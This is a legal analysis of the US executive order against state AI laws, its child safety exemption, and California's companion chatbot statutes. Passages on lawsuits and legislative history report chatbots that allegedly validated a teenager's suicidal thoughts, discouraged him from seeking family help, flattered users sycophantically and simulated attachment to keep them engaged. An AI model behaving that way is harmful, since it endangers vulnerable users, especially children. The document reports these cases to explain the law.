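# The child safety exemption in the US order against state AI laws, and how state chatbot laws stand under it

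## What the order exempts and whom the exemption binds

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to work against state laws on artificial intelligence and asks two White House advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt many of them. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The state laws at risk include those on companion chatbots, such as California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026. Companion chatbots are AI systems that talk like a person and can sustain a social relationship with their user. Much of the case for regulating them concerns children, and section 8(b)(i) of the order contains an exemption for "child safety protections". Lawyers disagree about how far that exemption reaches, which depends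 largely on where it appears in the order.

In the order's opening section, Trump made three complaints about state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). The first was that fifty states create fifty regulatory regimes, and that start-ups in particular struggle to comply with them all. The second was that some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; the one law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The third was that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. On the first complaint, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, said at the signing that there were more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures and that over 100 had already passed, according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025).

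Trump acted alone because Congress had twice declined to limit state AI laws. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) describes how Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws to the 2025 budget bill, and how lawmakers later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill. According to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The last version of that moratorium had an exception for child online safety, so the exemption in the order had a precedent.

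### What an executive order can do to state law

An executive order binds the people who work for the President. It directs how they use powers that Congress or the Constitution has already given them, and it does not change state law. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Order 14365 does not purport to preempt any state law. Under the order, officials can go to court, withhold money and ask Congress for a statute.

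Only federal law can preempt state law. Congress can pass a statute that expressly displaces state rules, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with an existing federal statute. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. State AI laws have little federal law to conflict with. Congress has enacted no comprehensive framework, and a state law is not preempted merely because the federal government would prefer a different policy, as *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains.

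That gap helps to explain the administration's interest in the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from it a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has not acted. The core rule is that a state may not discriminate in favor of its own businesses over those from elsewhere. A looser test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), applies to laws that treat local and outside businesses alike. Such a law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California animal welfare law despite the law's large effects on a national market. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a commentary in a conservative outlet, concedes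 that state AI laws apply equally to local and outside firms. The government would therefore have to win most of these cases under *Pike*, where recent law favors the states.

### The order's working parts

Section 3 required the Attorney General to set up, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. That policy, stated in section 2, is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Task Force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

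Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names the "onerous" ones (the Commerce evaluation). At a minimum, the Secretary must identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary must also mark laws for referral to the Task Force. Section 5(a) makes states with listed laws ineligible for some of the money in the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. They would lose access to the money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, which Bullock puts at an estimated $21 billion or more across all states. Section 5(b) requires every agency to consider whether it can reserve its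 discretionary grants for states that either have no conflicting AI law or sign an agreement not to enforce the one they have.

Bullock thinks section 5 has the most potential to change what states do. A legislature may drop a bill for fear of losing funds for years, whatever a court would eventually decide, and small rural states need broadband money more than California or New York does. Nobody yet knows whether the threat is lawful. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation over comparable grant conditions, which concerned immigration enforcement. But states would find it harder to win under the broadband statute, because in suits brought under it courts can overturn a funding decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

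Sections 6 and 7 give tasks to two regulators. Within 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's governing statute covers telecommunications, and Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a staunch supporter of preemption, who thinks the agency is highly unlikely to succeed.

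The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days from the signing to issue a policy statement based on a novel theory. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and under that theory, a state law that requires a model to change truthful outputs forces the company to deceive, so federal law preempts it. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, but companies or the Justice Department could cite it in court.

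The last task, in section 8(a), requires the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (Sacks, at the signing) and the President's science and technology adviser to jointly recommend legislation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

### The four exempted subjects

Section 8(b) provides that the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" four subjects, the first of which is child safety protections. The order does not define the term or set an age limit, and it leaves open whether a law that covers all users counts as one when children are among those who benefit.

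The second subject is AI computing capacity and data centers, with an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms". The exception is awkwardly worded but, sensibly read, lets the White House still propose changes to general construction permit rules, even where these changes override state rules that affect data centers. The third subject is how state agencies buy and use AI. The last is "other topics as shall be determined", and the order does not specify who determines them or when. The law firm Moore & Van Allen (2025) reads this as giving the administration some flexibility to leave further topics to the states.

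The phrase "otherwise lawful" limits the exemption to state laws with no other legal defect. A child safety law that violates the First Amendment, or that an existing federal statute already preempts, falls outside section 8(b). The Task Force's job is to argue that state laws have such defects, so a successful suit would remove a law from the exemption. The phrase "relating to" favors the states because it is broad enough to cover a law that deals with child safety among other things, but it does not settle whether the exemption would then cover the whole statute or only the provisions about children. Chatbot laws often raise this question because many of them combine duties owed to minors with duties owed to everyone.

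### Two readings

Read literally, the exemption in section 8(b) restricts only "the legislative recommendation". Sections 3 to 7 contain no exception for child safety or for any of the other three subjects. Bullock concludes that the Task Force could sue a state over a child safety law, and an agency could withhold a grant because of one, without departing from the order. Even if the White House ignored section 8(b), a state could not enforce the exemption, because section 9(c) disclaims any right enforceable against the United States. The state could still defend its law under the Constitution and federal statutes.

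Some law firms have given clients a more reassuring reading. Baker Botts wrote that the order exempts child safety protections from "the preemption framework" and that this likely shields the core provisions of most chatbot bills. It saw more uncertainty for bills like Oregon's SB 1546, which covers users of all ages. Moore & Van Allen went further and wrote that state laws on child safety "will not be subject to a preemption challenge". Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* quotes section 8(b) directly after an assurance from Sacks that the administration will leave child safety laws alone, as though the section confirmed the assurance. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, where they found "no explicit promise" that the Attorney General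 or the agencies would spare such laws.

Section 1 of the order gives the broad reading limited support, though these firms do not rely on it. The Task Force may challenge only laws inconsistent with the policy of a minimally burdensome national framework, and Trump wrote in section 1 that the framework should ensure "that children are protected". A law that protects children might therefore count as consistent with the policy. But section 2, which sets out the policy, does not mention children, and the sentence in section 1 concerns what Congress should enact. At most, that sentence gives the Attorney General a reason for restraint in challenging such laws.

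The drafting history also favors the literal reading. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported on a leaked draft on 19 November, three weeks before the signing. *Rumored Trump EO*, an online post, reproduces the draft's text, but the poster transcribed it with ChatGPT and checked it only quickly, so small differences in wording should be treated with some caution. Section 8 of the draft was a single sentence with no exemptions, and section 1 did not mention children. The White House added the exemptions and the mention of children before the signing. It also narrowed the enforcement sections. Under the draft, the Task Force was to challenge "State AI laws" in general, but the final text covers only those inconsistent with the order's policy, and the broadband penalty in section 5(a) now falls on states with "onerous" laws. So the drafters softened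 sections 3 and 5 in the same weeks that they wrote the child safety exemption, yet they put that exemption only in section 8.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). She quoted the mandate from section 3, listed the offices that would supply members, and repeated the duty to consult White House advisers about which state laws "warrant challenge". The memo contains no exemption for child safety or anything else, so it places no limits on the Task Force beyond those in the order. Since most of the memo restates section 3, the omission is weak evidence of any plan to challenge child safety laws.

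The remaining support for the broad reading comes from officials' public statements. Hendrix reported that at the signing Sacks gave child safety as an example of state regulation that the administration would protect, adding "we're not pushing back on that". The remark carries some weight because the Task Force must consult the holder of Sacks's post, but it is a statement of intent that a later official can drop without breaking any rule. Some right-leaning commentators nonetheless expect agencies to use their discretion to leave child safety laws alone. Bullock doubts that such a blanket policy is workable, since "child safety" is a broad category and states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws. The broad reading may correctly predict how officials behave, but it is wrong about the order's text.

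### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The exemption binds only one document, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was released on 20 March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) explains that the framework is four pages long and has no binding force. Protecting children is the first of the framework's seven headings. The White House asks Congress to give parents tools to manage their children's privacy, screen time and accounts. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to adopt "commercially reasonable" age assurance, which means establishing a user's age, for example through parental attestation. They would also need features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House also asks Congress to avoid ambiguous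 content standards and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It says states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is inherently interstate and bears on foreign policy and national security. It also says states should not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

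The recommendations then list what Congress should leave alone, and the list differs from the order's exemption. Section 8(b) protects "State AI laws" on child safety, meaning laws written about AI. The recommendations protect "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including material that AI generates. Such a ban applies to anybody, whatever tools they use, whereas SB 243 applies only to operators of companion chatbots. A second passage preserves the states' power to enforce laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". Grammatically, those laws are examples of generally applicable ones, though a state might rely on the word "particular" to argue otherwise.

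Child safety advocates told The Daily Signal they feared that any state law referring to data, AI or algorithmic systems might not be protected, because it applies to a specific technology. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, told the same outlet that the key to the framework was a bipartisan consensus on protecting children, but he was describing new federal protections, not leaving state ones in place.

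The White House kept part of the promise it made in section 8(b). The order ruled out any proposal to preempt lawful state AI laws on child safety. The recommendations do not single out any child safety law for preemption, and one that imposes no undue burden and does not regulate AI development would survive. But the recommendations would allow Congress to preempt the burdensome ones. They also narrow the data center exemption to state zoning laws. Only the exemption for states' own use of AI is unchanged. Because of section 9(c), no state can sue the White House over these differences.

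### The recommendations in Congress

By the end of November 2026 Congress had enacted no preemption statute, and the bills before it treated state child safety laws differently. Two days before the White House published its recommendations, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would impose a federal duty of care on chatbot developers and restrict state regulation of AI. But its online safety provisions for children would set a minimum, so states could still pass laws that give minors "greater protection". On 20 March a group of House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which according to Crossan and colleagues would repeal the order.

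In June the White House was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years, according to an Axios report relayed in Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and an age verification requirement, with Blackburn leading work on the text. The deal would have blocked state child safety rules on AI in exchange for federal ones, unless the negotiators wrote in an exception.

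That month, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft with the same three-year term. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the draft, called the Great American AI Act. Its subjects include workforce development, cybersecurity and international standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the provisions on the most advanced models matter most for many AI companies. These provisions cover transparency, safety incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification.

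The same two members' FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the leading House bill, and it would restrict the states less than the White House proposed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), section 9(b) would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Savings clauses, which list what a statute leaves untouched, preserve protections for minors as well as generally applicable law. A state law protecting children would therefore not have to be generally applicable to be preserved, which brings the bill closer to section 8(b) than the White House's own recommendations are. The clause for minors would not cover chatbot duties owed to adults, but those duties might be preserved by another savings clause, for rules on those who deploy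 or use AI, or might fall outside the three restricted areas.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves that version's chances there.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Cruz had called off an earlier committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety bills. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether state child safety laws would survive the bill.

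## What state chatbot laws require

The child safety exemption fits duties owed only to minors better than duties owed to all users, including adults. Minors-only duties apply when a company knows or should know that a user is under 18. California's SB 243 contains both kinds. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second statute, SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's minors-only duties with much stricter ones in a separate chapter of state law.

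### Who must comply with SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions count toward that capability. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for tasks such as customer service, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, as well as stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

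It is less clear how the definition applies to general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) says that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, since many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty because companies must make subjective judgments, such as when repeated interactions become "sustained". The committee's reading seems better for ChatGPT, because the business exclusion covers only bots with no other use and some people have formed intense relationships with general-purpose chatbots.

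An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition has no size threshold and applies regardless of who built the underlying model, so a start-up that builds its own character on another company's model has the same duties as OpenAI.

### The duties in SB 243

SB 1119 deletes the minors-only duties in SB 243. It sets no special date for the deletion, so the duties should lapse on 1 January 2027, the usual start date for a California law passed in 2026.

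| Duty | Type | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | All-user | From 1 January 2026 |
| Protocol on suicide and self-harm, with details on the operator's website | All-user | From 1 January 2026 |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All-user | From 1 January 2026 |
| Disclosure to known minors that they are talking to an AI | Minors-only | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2026 |
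| Reminder to known minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Minors-only | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2026 |
| Reasonable measures against sexual content for known minors | Minors-only | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2026 |
| Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | All-user | From 1 July 2027 |

The protocol is the strictest of the duties that cover all users, because an operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with anyone. The protocol must at least refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The operator decides most of the rest. SB 243 does not require it to alert the family, end the chat or have a person review the conversation.

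In the annual report, operators must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The report must not include personal information about users, and the office will post the data online. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators already need to be counting their referrals.

SB 243's duties specific to minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law does not require the operator to find out. The limit on sexual content covers only visual material and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, which leaves out much written sexual role-play.

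The only enforcement provision is a private right to sue. Any adult or minor who suffers an actual injury from a violation can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps plaintiffs whose injury is hard to value in money. A severability clause keeps the remaining duties in force if a court strikes one down.

### Why California rejected a stricter bill in 2025

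Lawmakers were responding to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the stricter bill, describes two of them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after he formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on Character.AI and told it about his suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from asking his family for help. SB 243's protocol directly addresses this kind of failure, but the law's limit on sexual content might not have covered Setzer's written exchanges.

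AB 1064 would have gone further and barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and engaging in erotic interactions. Excessive sycophancy also counted, which the bill defined as putting validation of a user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

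The bill's supporters argued that the deaths resulted from design choices, because companies build chatbots to simulate attachment and keep users engaged. If they are right, a notice or a hotline number would not address the cause. A coalition of opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. An operator would be liable, it said, even if its chatbot gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder, so operators could safely comply only by excluding everyone under 18.

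Newsom agreed with the opponents on this point. He signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064 hours later, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). In his veto message he wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and he promised to work on a new bill the next year. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Whatever effect the lobbying had, the objection to the wording was serious, because "foreseeably capable" covers the worst reply a chatbot might give, and a developer can make bad replies less likely but can hardly rule them out.

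Common Sense Media and OpenAI then planned rival ballot measures. OpenAI's largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems, as CalMatters (2026) reported. Under both proposals, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. On 9 January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The alliance was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had actively opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

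The merged measure would have required age checks, parental controls and independent audits. One critic told LAist that amending the measure would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, making it hard to respond to new dangers. In March a coalition of child safety and civil society groups published an open letter opposing the measure, and the sponsors halted their campaign. Legislators then used the measure's framework as the starting point for SB 1119.

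### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its main chapter, "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the measure (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The company may have had little to lose, because a year earlier it had announced controls that let parents link to a teenager's account, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive alerts about acute distress, and the new law requires its competitors to offer similar features.

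The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. Operators that determine age would do so mainly from a signal that phones and computers will send to apps from 2027 under another California law. The signal is based on the age bracket a parent enters when setting up a child's device. An operator that bars children altogether has far fewer duties, but it must check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

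Operators that let children use a chatbot must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. They must limit each child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators must assess its risks to children and reduce them. They may not sell a child's data gathered through the chatbot or use the child's personal information from conversations to target advertising.

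The law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. Several, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, resemble items in AB 1064. Others concern emotional attachment, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. The "reasonable measures" standard addresses the main objection to AB 1064, because an operator can comply even if its chatbot might still produce a harmful reply.

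Under the statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators must alert parents to such a threat, but the statute doesn't require this if they provide the crisis line connection. An operator must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows of a death or serious self-harm linked to the child's conversations with the chatbot.

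Adam's Law relies more on public enforcement than SB 243 does. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and their parents can also sue over the main safeguards, but they must prove actual harm and get no fixed minimum in damages. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

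The bill changed in several ways that industry groups might have wanted, though its history does not prove that they caused the changes. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step but opposed it unless amended. The July version still required annual audits, required default notices to linked parents within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk, and expressly allowed punitive damages. The final law contains none of these provisions. Operators instead need an audit every two years, with the first due in 2029 at the earliest, and those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

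The dates appear to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. The new duties on default settings, chatbot behavior and advertising start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion of SB 243's minors-only duties has no delayed date. During those six months, operators would not have to give known minors break reminders or a guaranteed disclosure that they are talking to an AI, and neither statute would limit sexual content for them. The all-user notice and suicide protocol would still apply.

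The split between the statutes also affects how the child safety exemption applies. Both the title and the text of Adam's Law are about children, whereas the duties left in SB 243 will all apply to users of any age, which makes them harder to fit within the exemption.

### Other states and the dispute over definitions

New York passed a chatbot law with suicide and self-harm safeguards in 2025, before California enacted SB 243. New York's definition of a companion chatbot, which AB 1064 borrowed, covers only chatbots that remember information about the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. SB 243's definition has no such list, so removing the unprompted questions might take a chatbot outside New York's law but would not by itself take it outside California's.

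By July 2026 New York's legislature had also passed S 9051, which builds on AB 1064. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the state consider aligning SB 1119 with the New York bill, to meet requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Adam's Law bars expressions of romantic interest and claims of a special relationship, but it does not ban simulated friendship as such. Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

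States also differ over when a company must treat a user as a minor. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills pending in March 2026. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's bill applied its rules on children to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a free chatbot without an account could fall outside them. Safety advocates called such wording a loophole, because a company could have good reason to think a user was a child and still owe no extra duties. Adam's Law largely closes that loophole by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to protect everyone. The question matters little for duties owed to all users, like those in Oregon's SB 1546.

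Companies have a reason to lobby over definitions, because getting a product excluded from a law's definition frees them from all of the law's duties for that product, while weakening one duty would still leave them subject to the others. McQue (2026), in the NPR investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products, and that Google was helping to write these laws while pushing for loopholes.

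### Suits under general law

States can also sue chatbot companies without relying on a chatbot law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes several legal theories. A plaintiff can argue that a chatbot is a defective product, that the company failed to warn of its dangers, or that the company was negligent. The suit over Setzer's death went forward on a product liability theory before the parties settled. A plaintiff can also argue that the company deceived consumers by marketing its chatbot as safe for children while concealing the risks. Attorneys general often bring deception claims like this under consumer protection statutes.

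On 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed the order, 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. They called these replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely.

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

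The order tells the Task Force to challenge "State AI laws", but statutes against deceptive business practices apply to businesses generally, not just AI companies. The statutes used in these suits may therefore not count as state AI laws, in which case the states would not need the child safety exemption to protect them.

Such suits can still change how a product works. California and 28 other states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children, and the company settled in August 2026. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion according to Lecher, or $18 billion according to the Associated Press. It also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and to stop notifying minors during school hours. But the case took almost three years and bound only Meta, whereas a chatbot statute can require every operator to act before anyone is hurt.

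## Which chatbot duties are exposed to federal challenge

Whether the child safety exemption covers a law depends on whom the law protects, but the strongest constitutional arguments against chatbot laws depend on whether the law controls what a company says. A duty can therefore fit the exemption well and still be hard to defend in court. Because a court can strike down one duty and leave the others in force, each of SB 243's seven duties has to be assessed separately.

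### Which duties are child safety protections

The order does not define child safety, so a reader could decide whether a duty is exempt by whom it protects or by why the legislature imposed it. Only three duties in SB 243 apply solely to minors: the AI disclosure, the break reminder and the limit on sexual content. If purpose counts, the suicide protocol and the annual report may also qualify, since the deaths of teenagers prompted the law. The words "relating to" in the exemption support this wider reading. But almost any safety rule for a consumer product protects some children, and an exemption that covered all such rules would have little to do with child safety.

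The warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors probably qualifies for the child safety exemption, because it is entirely about children even though every user sees it. The general notice that a chatbot is not human has the weakest claim to the exemption, because it protects anyone who might be fooled.

The suicide protocol is the hardest duty to classify because a crisis hotline is as useful to adults as to minors. A judge could in theory block the protocol for adults and keep it for minors, since the severability clause in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers individual applications of a provision as well as whole provisions. An operator would then have to work out a suicidal user's age before knowing whether the law required a referral, which is unnecessary now because the protocol covers everyone.

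Duties that apply only to minors are difficult to apply because a company must identify which users are minors. SB 243 avoids this problem by imposing those duties only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. But under Adam's Law, an operator that chooses not to determine users' ages will impose children's time limits on adults too. Opponents could then argue that a law written for children regulates everyone.

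### The dormant Commerce Clause

The federal government could challenge all seven duties in one suit based on interstate commerce. SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to a user in California, wherever the company is based, so the government would probably have to argue under *Pike* that the law's burden on trade is excessive.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes it difficult to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The producers said the ban in effect regulated farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that such effects are not enough to invalidate a law. The justices disagreed about how to weigh costs against benefits, and some thought judges had no way to compare producers' expenses with voters' moral objections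 to cruelty. A judge weighing the engineering costs of a chatbot law against the prevention of suicides would face a similar problem.

The government's better argument is that the rules accumulate. The Transparency Coalition, an AI policy group, counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in the first weeks of 2026, according to Baker Botts. A bill that had passed Washington's Senate provided for hourly disclosures to minors, while SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours. New York's S 9051 would stop chatbots from using personal pronouns with minors. A company can obey all of these rules by following the strictest, or it can vary its product by state. Either approach costs money, which is especially hard on a small firm. But pork producers lost their case even though they faced a larger expense, changing how they housed animals.

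### Children's privacy law and Section 230

Two existing federal statutes could preempt parts of a chatbot law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and it overrides inconsistent state rules. SB 243 does not regulate data collection, and the annual report it requires must leave out personal information, so it contains little that could conflict with the federal act. Adam's Law is more likely to be challenged because it restricts the sale of children's data and its use in advertising. But California could cite *Jones v. Google*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, held that state claims are not inconsistent with the act merely because they forbid the same conduct.

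Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies rely on it because their users write the posts, but a chatbot's replies come from the operator's own system. The statute does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, a remark that has no legal force but fits the statute's wording.

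Some operators have a stronger Section 230 argument than others. A start-up that displays replies from another company's model could argue that the other company provided the content, and a platform whose users write the characters could argue something similar about its users. Section 230 would still matter mainly for the limit on sexual content, because the notices, the protocol and the report are the operator's own obligations, and it can meet them without being responsible for each reply.

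### Notices, warnings and reports

Five of the seven duties require the operator to say something, and compelled disclosures are among the few things that section 4 of the order singles out.

The states' main authority is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own services, as long as the rule reasonably serves an interest such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Other compelled speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test.

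The notice that a chatbot is not human fits easily within *Zauderer*, because it is true and an operator must give it only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The disclosure to known minors is almost as safe. The break reminder adds advice to the facts, since it tells a child to take a break. The suitability warning goes furthest beyond the facts, because a company must say that its own product may be unsuitable for some children, and the company may disagree.

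A federal court can block a state law even when the law has a strong claim to be about child safety. On 6 November 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that stops Colorado, while the case continues, from enforcing a requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their services. The judge found that the provision would probably fail strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). The law had support from both parties, and its Republican sponsor, Rose Pugliese, defended it as "common-sense" and "family-focused" in Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025).

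NetChoice, the trade association that won in Colorado, has since challenged warning labels elsewhere. Its complaint against Minnesota (NetChoice, 2026) noted that Colorado's label was only for minors and asked the court to block Minnesota's too. Minnesota's law calls for a mental health warning at the login page, which NetChoice says turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that a suit against California's social media label, AB 56, followed in October. On 13 November, NetChoice sued New York over what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, called "state-scripted" messages, and it cited the Colorado injunction as a precedent (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). The Colorado injunction is preliminary, was appealed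 in December 2025 and does not bind judges in the other three states.

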